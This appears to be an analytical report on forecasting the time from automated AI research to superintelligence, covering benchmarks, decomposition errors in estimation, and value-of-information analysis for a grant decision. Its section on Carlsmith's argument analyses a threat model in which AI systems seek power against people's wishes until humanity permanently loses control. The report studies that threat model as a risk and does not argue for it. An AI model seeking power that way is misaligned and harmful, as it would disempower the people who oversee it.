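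The choice of measure affects the trend as well as the level. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. An analyst who hadn't chosen a measure beforehand could use the same experiment to argue that progress is accelerating or that it isn't. Efficiency is the better choice for the foundation's model because, in that model, taste makes each unit of experiment compute more productive.

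Jaffe and Sherburn's data also gives a rough value for *m*, the number of times taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute. Since December 2025, efficiency has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues use a conversion in which doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so *m* is about 1. In Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures model, taste doubles about every 8 points, so *m* is about 0.56. For better taste to sustain acceleration by itself, *r* must be at least 1.8 if *m* is 0.56, which is near the top of the central estimates for language models, but almost any *r* above 1 is enough if *m* is 1.

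When Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate into the AI Futures model and kept Kokotajlo's other settings, the share of simulations in which taste alone sustains acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend less than a year old continues, and that AI gets better at choosing which problems to work on as fast as it gets better at choosing experiments. TasteVal doesn't test how well AI chooses problems.

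TasteVal also can't show whether AI will have original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. But the human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not require new ideas. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

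### Saturated tests, tidy tasks and private data

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer show which is better. The sign of this is that models with clearly different abilities elsewhere get nearly the same score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks behind its time horizons as nearly saturated by early 2026. Longer tasks delay saturation, as do tasks without a practical maximum score. Jaffe and Sherburn designed theirs so that the best possible result is far beyond what experts achieve. They also compare new models with recent ones, because a comparison with the best human would not measure how much a model improves beyond that human's level.

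Tidy tasks are harder to notice, because scores keep rising as expected. METR (2026) tested how much tidiness mattered by asking four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes, without telling them who had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore measured AI against 68% instead of 100%, so that it didn't blame AI for the reviewers' inconsistency. OpenAI warns that automatic tests can also reject correct solutions, because they are sometimes too specific to the original one.

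A good remedy for benchmarks of this kind is to have the people who would use the work review it blind, with human work mixed in. Another is to make the task less tidy. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, so models had to work out what counted as progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54. But the experts had worked with the scoring visible, and their efficiency might have fallen just as much without it.

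AI companies have the best data on research speed and don't have to share it. Public records are a poor substitute. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares rates of discovery before and after January 2026. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August 2026, up from six in all of 2025. But seven public data series on better algorithms, including speed records for training a small language model, had shown no clear acceleration by then. Companies may have been finding better algorithms and keeping them secret.

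When a public series speeds up, the cause may be something other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Human researchers could have produced that acceleration without help from AI.

Private data becomes a problem when a company publishes a conclusion that outsiders can't recalculate. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress, but Kwa couldn't assess the claim because the method wasn't public. An outside team could inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement, or a regulator could require particular figures. The foundation could start smaller by asking Anthropic to disclose what share of their time its researchers spent coding before AI and what share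 they spend now, and to let reviewers rate a sample of old and new code without knowing which is which. If Anthropic agreed, Kwa's estimate would no longer depend on a guess about *β* or on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

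## When splitting a question makes the answer worse

Once the foundation's staff have a figure for each part of their model, they can combine the figures into an estimate of the gap. This estimate could be less accurate than a direct guess, even though it will look more rigorous. Psychologists have compared the two methods on questions whose answers they could look up, and splitting the question sometimes made people's answers several times worse.

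### Ten quantities with known answers

In experiments published in 1994, MacGregor and Armstrong collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people recruited through advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned each person either to guess the quantities directly or to estimate parts that multiply to give them. They scored each estimate by its *error ratio*, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the true value divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 10 means the estimate was ten times too high or too low.

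| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct guess | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
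| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities that run into millions, although the gains for shoes and trousers could have been due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong report an overall improvement of about 20-fold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error ratio from the other for each quantity and taking the median. Dividing the ratios instead gives a typical improvement of three- to fourfold.

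For the smaller quantities, splitting made three of the four estimates worse. Only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly more than chance, and there splitting made the estimates much worse. A quarter of those who split the question gave answers above half a million. The breakdown used the US population, which people misjudged by a factor of about two, and they were as unsure of each part as of the total.

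MacGregor and Armstrong found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier studies. On six questions with very large answers that people disagreed about, such as how much mail post offices handle, splitting cut the error ratio of the group's average estimate from 99.3 to 3.0. On five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the number of physicians, splitting raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

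This is probably because people have little feel for very large numbers. One of the earlier studies misprinted the number of cards sent to a radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

Splitting also made people slightly less overconfident. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within a tenth of the true value, and 11% were. Those who split the questions expected 33% to be that close, and 9% were.

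### Errors that point the same way

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting to work. The whole must be hard to estimate, people must be able to estimate each part with a smaller relative error than the whole, and the errors in the parts must not tend strongly in the same direction. For example, if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

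An error of that size could change the foundation's grant. Suppose the gap will actually be ten months, made up of five doublings of software efficiency that take two months each. If the staff overestimate both numbers by 20%, they get six doublings of 2.4 months, or 14.4 months, and wrongly conclude that the standby team is unnecessary. If they overestimate one number by 20% and underestimate the other by 20%, they get 9.6 months, which is nearly right.

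Errors like these often have a common cause. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do good research will probably expect both a slow first doubling and a long way to go afterwards. MacGregor's later guide, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends asking several people and averaging their answers. This reduces errors that differ between people but not the ones they share, so the staff should include people with different general views of AI.

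The foundation's question clearly meets the first condition, since nobody has experience of such a gap. MacGregor and Armstrong count a quantity as large if it has seven or more digits, but that test isn't much help here because the result depends on the units. A year is 12 months or about 31 million seconds. It is less clear whether the question meets the second condition. There is some data on how quickly software improves now, but the number of doublings between automated research and AI that outclasses top experts may be no easier to guess than the gap itself.

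### Branches that nobody drew

Splitting a question can also make the answer worse when some of the parts are left out. Engineers draw *fault trees* to show everything that could go wrong with a system. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had branches for the battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. A second group of mechanics did the same with three of the branches removed. The second group should have put all the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems", but that category grew only about half as much as it should have.

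*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject allowed more for missing branches, but still not enough. So adding a branch for "some other way" to a tree of routes to an intelligence explosion helps only partly, because analysts will probably give that branch too little weight.

Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Each suggests a different precaution: listing causes before looking at the tree, defining the branches more clearly, or warning people that the tree is incomplete.

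Listing more possibilities can distort judgments too. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" therefore seems more likely than "death from an accident", although both describe the same event. Spelling out what a possibility includes, called *unpacking*, raises the probability people give it and lowers the probability they give the alternatives.

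Doctors make this mistake too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and their average for "none of the above" was 50%. The other half were given a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They gave those three conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

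The researchers also asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164%, although exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. When medical students judged only two outcomes, the man surviving his hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% even with two possibilities, so analysts can't rely on a standard correction.

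Unpacking can change decisions as well as estimates. In another of Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments, 20% of medical students recommended a brain scan for a patient with a headache when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause. When it also mentioned four other, more serious conditions, 32% did. A briefing for the foundation's board that lists five ways takeoff could be fast but gives "slow takeoff" a single line could have a similar effect. The staff should describe both possibilities in equal detail.

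### Subquestions for language models

Language models can research far more subquestions than any panel of people could. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tests whether researching subquestions improves forecasts. The study used 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a particular drug. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question, once with this material and once without.

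Bosse and colleagues scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Adding subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples, so chance could still explain the difference.

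Even if the gain is real, splitting may not have caused it. GPT-5 researched the subquestions two days after the main questions, so the second set of forecasts used newer information as well as more of it. A fairer test would put the same extra effort into the main question when the subquestions are researched. Gemini used the subforecasts only as background reading, without combining them by any rule, so the result is weak evidence on whether multiplying probabilities works.

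The improvement in the score came entirely from better calibration, meaning that the probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. All the models in the study tended to overestimate how often the answer would be yes, and the subquestions may simply have reduced that tendency.

Telling a model to reason more formally can also make its forecasts worse. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. Most prompts made almost no difference to accuracy. Mentioning how often similar events happen helped slightly, but encouraging Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster revises a starting probability as evidence comes in, made accuracy much worse. Those models are now old, and current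 ones may respond differently.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Researchers could check the answers to all the questions in these tests within months, but nobody can calculate an error ratio for a chain of premises about the next half-century. The best-known example of such a chain is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021. It estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

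The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help those plans. Each probability below assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
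| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

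Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Optimistic inputs gave about 1%, and pessimistic inputs gave about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

Open Philanthropy's reviewers gave their own probabilities for the premises. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, their median result was 9.15%, but individual results varied widely, and a few reviewers were reluctant to accept the breakdown.

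### The multiple-stage fallacy

A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe means about 95% confidence that there won't be one, which the commenter thought was far too high. The probability given to each premise looks cautious by itself, but multiplying six of them produces a bold conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which an analyst can make almost any outcome seem unlikely by listing enough steps towards it. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, made the same criticism of Carlsmith's estimate.

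The usual example is election forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate who had already survived four stages would probably have had a better than even chance at the fifth. This suggests that 2% was too low, although Trump's win doesn't prove it.

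When people estimate the chance of each step in an argument, they find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose six premises all depend on whether AI's goals are hard to control. Each premise has a 90% chance if they are and a 30% chance if they aren't, and the two cases are equally likely. Each premise by itself then has a 60% chance. Multiplying 60% six times gives less than 5%, but the true chance that all six hold is almost 27%. An analyst who fully accounted for the earlier premises would give the six premises, in order, chances of 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, because each premise that holds is evidence that control is hard.

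Reluctance to give very high probabilities makes this worse. If an analyst never goes above 95%, splitting a certainty into ten steps turns it into a 60% chance. The conclusion may also be true even if one premise is false.

Carlsmith discusses all three problems and replies that an argument with few premises, or a direct guess, can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do require many conditions. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is weak evidence, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make the two versions agree.

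Carlsmith's chain seems less vulnerable than Silver's because its probabilities are explicitly conditional. Carlsmith explains that the fourth is as high as 65% because large failures are much more likely if the second and third premises are true. The total is low mostly because of the two premises at 40%. Doubling both would raise it to about 21%, so critics who find 5% absurdly low should mainly argue about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain a trillion-dollar failure. Those two premises could still be correlated, since whatever makes safe systems hard to build might also make failures hard to contain.

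Soares prefers to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, partly because many groups are developing AI and any of them could cause a disaster. But this list can leave out ways people might survive even if some of those things go wrong, just as Carlsmith's list can leave out routes to disaster.

A numbered chain of premises can also omit an important assumption. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for this kind of risk needs a strong version of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, roughly the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power helps achieve almost any goal. Thorstad finds that the leading defences don't establish a strong enough version. The thesis isn't one of Carlsmith's six premises, but it supports the third and fourth. If Thorstad's argument persuaded a reader to lower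 the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 10%, the overall probability would fall below 1%.

### What distributions change

In MTAIR's Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument, more uncertainty about each premise lowered the median risk but barely moved the mean. A chain of two premises shows why. Suppose disaster requires both premises to be true, and an analyst thinks each premise is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. The possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. If survival requires both premises instead, the median chance of survival is 9%, so the median chance of disaster is 91%. The same uncertainty lowers the median risk in the first case and raises it in the second, without changing the mean in either.

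Giving each premise a probability distribution doesn't fix the multiple-stage fallacy, because the Analytica model treats the distributions as independent. If an analyst's two premises are equally likely to be both at 10% or both at 90%, the correlation raises their mean product, which is the estimated risk, from 25% to 41%. Widening independent distributions without changing their means shifts only the median risk.

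The model implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1%, but the reviewers' actual median was 9.15%. This gap probably also comes from treating the six answers as independent. Real reviewers are probably more consistent, but the model draws each answer separately, so a simulated expert can be pessimistic about five premises and extremely optimistic about the sixth, which pulls the product close to zero.

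The width of the distributions does matter for the foundation, because its board wants to know the chance that the gap is under twelve months, and that depends on the whole range of possible gaps. If the staff's best guess is 20 months and they ignore their uncertainty, they would put that chance at zero. But if the gap could easily be half or twice as long, the chance is substantial.

### Five checks on the combined answer

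1. **Estimate the whole directly as well.** Each member of staff should privately write down the chance of a gap under twelve months before seeing the model's answer.

2. **Compare the two answers and explain any difference.** Hillebrandt (2026), in *Paper-to-Forecast*, describes an automated system that does this. Its combined estimates sometimes differed from its direct ones, often because the breakdown had missed a connection between the parts. The system usually settled on a figure in between, but Hillebrandt doesn't report which estimates were more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong mention research showing that people also tend to average conflicting estimates. The staff should look for a mistake first, because averaging would keep half of it.

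3. **Write each probability as conditional on the earlier ones.** If the first doubling takes only a month, a shortage of experiment compute is probably not holding research back much, so the later doublings are more likely to be short too. Asking "how likely is this, given that the first doubling took a month?" makes that connection harder to forget.

4. **Add a branch for omitted routes.** Because people give such branches too little weight, the staff should spend some time listing what might belong there before they choose a number. The automated researchers might discover a completely new way to build AI, for example, or a government might stop the work halfway through.

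5. **Try a second breakdown.** The staff's model multiplies doublings by the time each one takes. They could instead start from the 50 professions in their question and ask when AI would pass the blind trial in 45 of them. They would then notice that the trial takes place only once a year, which the first model ignores. If AI reached the required standard three months after automating research, the next trial could be anything from a day to a year away. The recorded gap would be between three and fifteen months, with about a one in four chance of exceeding twelve. The staff could fix this by holding the trial every month.

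## Rank subquestions by their value for a decision

The foundation's staff have time to study only one or two parts of their model before the board's decision on 31 March. The most uncertain part may be less useful to study than another, because the board might make the same grant whatever the study found. Decision analysts compare possible studies by their *decision value of information*, the expected gain from making the decision after seeing a study's results rather than before.

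### Three measures

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the central formula for the value of information in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. In 1966, Ronald Howard defined this value as a price, which *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) describes as the most a decision-maker would pay to learn something before acting.

In the formulas below, *a* is an option, *s* is the true state of the world, and U(a, s) is the payoff from choosing *a* when *s* is true. E is the average over everything the decision-maker doesn't yet know, and maxₐ means taking the best option.

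The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the gain from learning everything relevant before choosing:

EVPI = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

In the first term, the decision-maker learns *s* and then picks the best option. In the second, they pick the option with the best average payoff without knowing *s*.

The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the gain from learning the exact answer to one subquestion, *φ*, while everything else stays uncertain:

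EVPPI = E[maxₐ E(U(a, s) | φ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the gain from a real study, whose result *x* may be misleading:

EVSI = E[maxₐ E(U(a, s) | x)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

*Value of Information* (2017) notes that EVPI is an upper limit on the value of any research, and EVPPI is the limit for a study of only the part it covers. If a study costs more than its limit, the staff can reject it without estimating its accuracy. None of the three measures can be negative for a single decision-maker, who can always ignore the result. The formulas assume that only the average payoff matters, so a board that dislikes risk might pay more or less than they indicate.

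### A standby team or a doctoral programme

Suppose the staff are confident that AI will automate research in about 2028, so the board's choice depends on how long the gap lasts. The staff give a 40% chance to a fast takeoff, meaning a gap of less than twelve months, and score how useful each project would be with and without one.

| | Fast takeoff (40%) | Slow takeoff (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
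| Standby team | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Doctoral programme | 10 | 70 | 46 |

If the board chooses now, it should fund the standby team, which scores 52 on average. If it learned the length of the gap first, it would score 100 in a fast takeoff and 70 in a slow one, for an average of 82. Perfect information is therefore worth 30 points.

A real study will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one is right 80% of the time, whether takeoff is fast or not. It will then indicate a fast takeoff 44% of the time. When it does, the chance of a fast takeoff rises to 73%, and the standby team scores 78.2 on average. The other 56% of the time, the chance falls to 14%, so the board switches to the doctoral programme, which scores 61.4 on average. The overall average is 68.8, which makes the study worth 16.8 points.

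A study that is right 55% of the time is worth only 0.3 points. If it points to a slow takeoff, the chance of a fast one falls to 35%, and the doctoral programme is barely ahead, at 48.8 to 48.2. The two projects are equally good when the chance of a fast takeoff is about 36%. A study that is right less than 54.5% of the time couldn't lower the chance that far, so it would be worth nothing.

Information has no value for a decision if it can't change the choice. If the standby team scored 75 in a slow takeoff instead of 20, it would be the better project in both cases. Learning the length of the gap would then be worth nothing to the board, although the question would be just as interesting and uncertain.

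Answering one subquestion is usually worth much less than answering the main question. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 50% if small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models, and 30% if they aren't. The staff think both cases are equally likely. In the first case the board would fund the standby team and score 60, and in the second it would fund the doctoral programme and score 52. The average is 56, so an exact answer to the subquestion is worth 4 points.

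### Subtracting cost and delay

To decide whether a study is worthwhile, the staff need to subtract its cost, measured on the same scale as the payoffs, from the expected value of the information it would provide. Statisticians call the result the expected net benefit of sampling and often use it to choose a sample size.

Suppose the staff are considering two studies. An audit of company records would be right 80% of the time, but it would cost $2 million and take a year. A survey would be right 65% of the time, cost $200,000, and be ready before the board meets. The money for either study would come from the $20 million grant, and a grant that is 10% smaller achieves 10% less. A standby team that starts a year late would score 60 in a fast takeoff instead of 100, because it would have less time to prepare. The other scores stay the same.

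| Study | Value before cost | After cost | After cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 16.8 | 9.9 | −1.6 |
| Survey | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The delay makes the audit worse than choosing immediately, though it would otherwise look better. The board could avoid much of the delay by paying for the standby team's first year while the audit runs. This would make the audit more valuable, as long as the board could still move the rest of the money to the doctoral programme.

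### What a tornado diagram leaves out

Analysts often choose what to study using *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. In the simplest version, they move each input in turn from a low value to a high one, keep the others at their best guesses, and draw a bar showing the range of outputs. They sort the bars from longest to shortest, which gives the chart the shape of a tornado. Davidson used this kind of analysis to test which inputs most affected the length of takeoff.

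An input can have a long bar and still not matter for the choice. Suppose safety research in general could turn out to be half or twice as useful as the staff think, which would halve or double every score in their table. The standby team's average would range from 26 to 104, by far the longest bar. But the team would beat the doctoral programme across that whole range, so the board would gain nothing by finding out. The team's average ranges only from 44 to 60 depending on whether small experiments are a good guide, but finding that out is worth 4 points because the answer can change the grant.

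As *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains, EVPPI is also a measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't measure the same thing as changing one input at a time. The guide also applies the method to problems where the benefit is a more precise estimate rather than a better choice. This use is closer to ranking subquestions by how much their answers would change beliefs.

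The two approaches can lead to different research priorities. When Falcy compared them using a model of steelhead, a harvested fish, ranking birth and survival rates by their effect on population growth gave different priorities from ranking them by EVPI. The size of the difference depended on how uncertain the rates were and how managers weighed risks against rewards.

The staff can make a tornado diagram more useful by marking any point on each bar where the best project changes. An input whose bar has no mark can't change the choice by itself, though it might together with another input.

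### Clinical research

Health economists have used these measures more than almost anyone else. They work out the value of better information for one patient, then multiply by the number of patients who will face the same treatment decision. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) uses EVPPI to compare the value of researching different groups of uncertain inputs.

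*Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests* gives an example from the diagnosis of acute kidney injury. Removing all uncertainty about whether to use the NephroCheck test would be worth £11.62 per patient, or about £66 million over ten years. Knowing the baseline probabilities exactly would be worth £19.29 million, and knowing the costs exactly would be worth £8.98 million. More accurate quality-of-life scores would be worth nothing, because they wouldn't change which test to use.

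It is less clear whether such figures change what funders do. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested the method at SWOG, a large US network for cancer trials. They valued nine proposed trials at between −$2.1 billion and $16.46 billion. Committee members scored each proposal before and after seeing its value. Eight scores changed, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. The most valuable proposal, a trial for cancers of unknown origin, had the worst score beforehand and was tied for the worst afterwards.

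The negative values arose mainly because some of the drugs were very expensive. A decision-maker can ignore a result, which would keep its value from falling below zero, but a successful trial could lead doctors to adopt a drug that costs more than its health benefits are worth by the usual standards. Some investigators thought it unfair to penalise a trial for a price they didn't control, so Carlson and colleagues also calculated values without treatment costs, and every proposal then had a positive value. In the final survey, 42% of committee members supported adding the method to their reviews, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

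An earlier British test had a similar outcome. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) applied the method to topics that the National Health Service's research programme was considering, including screening for an eye disease. According to Carlson and colleagues, the British committees found the results interesting, but the results didn't change their decisions. Each topic took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks, which fitted the programme's timetable. The foundation's staff would have just enough time to finish a similar exercise before March.

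NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments, recommended the method in 2004 and 2008. The slides *Value of Information Analysis* report that NICE's research recommendations had little effect on which studies funders commissioned. Andronis found that health funders didn't formally use such methods to set priorities. One possible reason Andronis discussed was doubt about whether the results were valid.

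Value-of-information analysis can still help researchers decide when to stop studying a question. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, from January 2026, covers research on how to run clinical trials, such as which recruitment methods work. The guidance already had five criteria for deciding whether to test a method again, but evidence is so sparse that researchers applying them would rarely have grounds to stop. The update adds a sixth criterion based on value of information.

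In at least one case, researchers did carry out a trial after assessing the value of further research. Hospitals had widely adopted negative pressure wound therapy, in which a device applies a vacuum to an open wound, with little evidence. The programme that made the assessment also ran a pilot trial with 40 patients. A full trial followed, and *Clinical and cost effectiveness of negative pressure wound therapy* (2025) reports that the therapy was neither clinically effective nor cost-effective for these wounds. The trial might have gone ahead without the assessment, since a costly treatment with little evidence was an obvious thing to test.

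### Why whooping cranes abandoned their nests

Wildlife managers have used the method to choose between explanations. In 2001, conservationists began releasing captive-bred whooping cranes in Wisconsin to establish a new migratory population. By spring 2009 the birds had laid eggs in 41 nests, but only three nests had hatched chicks and only one chick had fledged. *Which uncertainty?* (Runge, Converse and Lyons, 2011) describes a workshop where experts proposed 34 explanations for the failures and kept the eight they found most plausible. Ten experts then predicted how well seven management strategies would work if each explanation were true.

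Without further research, the best strategy was to restore meadows, which would give the birds more food. It scored 0.590 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined four objectives. Choosing a strategy after learning the true explanation would raise the expected score to 0.707, a gain of 0.117. The table shows where most of that gain came from.

| Explanation | Experts' weight | Score if managers restore meadows | Score of the best strategy | Share of the gain |
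|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive birds off nests | 29.1% | 0.373 | 0.589 | 54% |
| People disturb the birds | 10.0% | 0.363 | 0.740 | 32% |
| Biologists remove eggs from nests that aren't really abandoned | 4.4% | 0.436 | 0.662 | 8% |
| Birds reared by people in costumes don't learn to nest | 11.9% | 0.429 | 0.485 | 6% |
| The refuge has too little food | 22.8% | 0.992 | 0.992 | Under 1% |

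Each share is the weight times the difference between the two scores, divided by 0.117. Lack of food was the second most likely explanation, but confirming it had almost no value because managers already planned to restore meadows. Disturbance was less than half as likely but accounted for about a third of the gain. Research on the number of breeding pairs would have been worth nothing by itself, because restoring meadows gave the most pairs under every explanation.

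The best strategy, restoring meadows, would have revealed little about the cause. Managers would have learned most by killing black flies if they could measure results very precisely, and otherwise by leaving eggs in the nests or swapping them for older ones.

The International Crane Foundation's *Partnership Study on Nesting Success of Eastern Migratory Whooping Cranes* reports that biologists tested the leading explanation by treating two rivers in 2011 and 2012 with a bacterium that controls black flies. The next spring they left the rivers untreated, and birds abandoned 17 of 20 nests within four days. *Examination of multiple working hypotheses to address reproductive failure* (Barzen, Converse and colleagues, 2018) found that suppressing the flies doubled the chance of hatching but didn't improve overall reproductive success. The study also tested the effects of captivity and inexperience,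 but not disturbance, which was the second most valuable explanation to check.

It is hard to say how much the ranking contributed. Converse worked on both studies, but black flies were also the explanation experts thought most likely, so a vote would have put them first too. The experiment also showed a weakness in the ranking's inputs. The experts had predicted that, if flies were the cause, killing them would nearly triple the number of young per pair, but they seem to have overlooked how many chicks would die after hatching.

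For the next ranking, *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020) asked experts how management would affect each of the two stages, nesting and the survival of chicks to fledging. Journey North's *Low Chick Survival* (2017) reports that predators and inexperienced parents were among the most valuable explanations for chick deaths to investigate.

### Harder cases in AI strategy

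A brief search of research papers found no calculation of this kind for an AI strategy question. Funders may have made some privately or posted them on forums. Anyone who tries one will run into several problems that are milder in medicine or wildlife management.

People disagree about the payoffs. A trustee might give the doctoral programme only 30 points in a slow takeoff, because many graduates would take jobs that speed up AI. That change alone lowers the value of perfect information from 30 points to 6. The staff can repeat the calculation with each trustee's scores to see whether the same study comes first. In the crane workshop, the experts weighted the four objectives differently, but every set of weights led to the same strategy. Trustees also don't have to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be in absolute terms. Multiplying every score by a thousand makes all the studies more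 valuable but doesn't change their order before costs are subtracted.

The staff may also be unable to defend the 40% estimate for a fast takeoff. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) extends the method to sets of probabilities. If the staff can say only that the chance is between 20% and 60%, perfect information is worth between 18 and 32 points. Even 18 points justifies looking for a cheap, accurate study.

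When several people make the decision, the value of information depends on whose beliefs the staff use. A trustee who gives a fast takeoff a 5% chance would value perfect information at only 4.5 points, and one who gives it 90% would value it at only 5, because each is already almost sure of the answer. If the board acts on the average of their probabilities, 47.5%, the same information is worth about 26 points.

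Other organisations may also use the result. Health economists can multiply a result's value for one patient by the number of patients because doctors face similar choices and mostly want the same thing. Governments and AI companies have different options from the foundation and may have conflicting aims, so the staff could instead calculate the value separately for one or two named organisations and multiply each figure by the chance that the organisation would act on the result. For a ministry with a 5% chance of using a study, they would multiply by 0.05.

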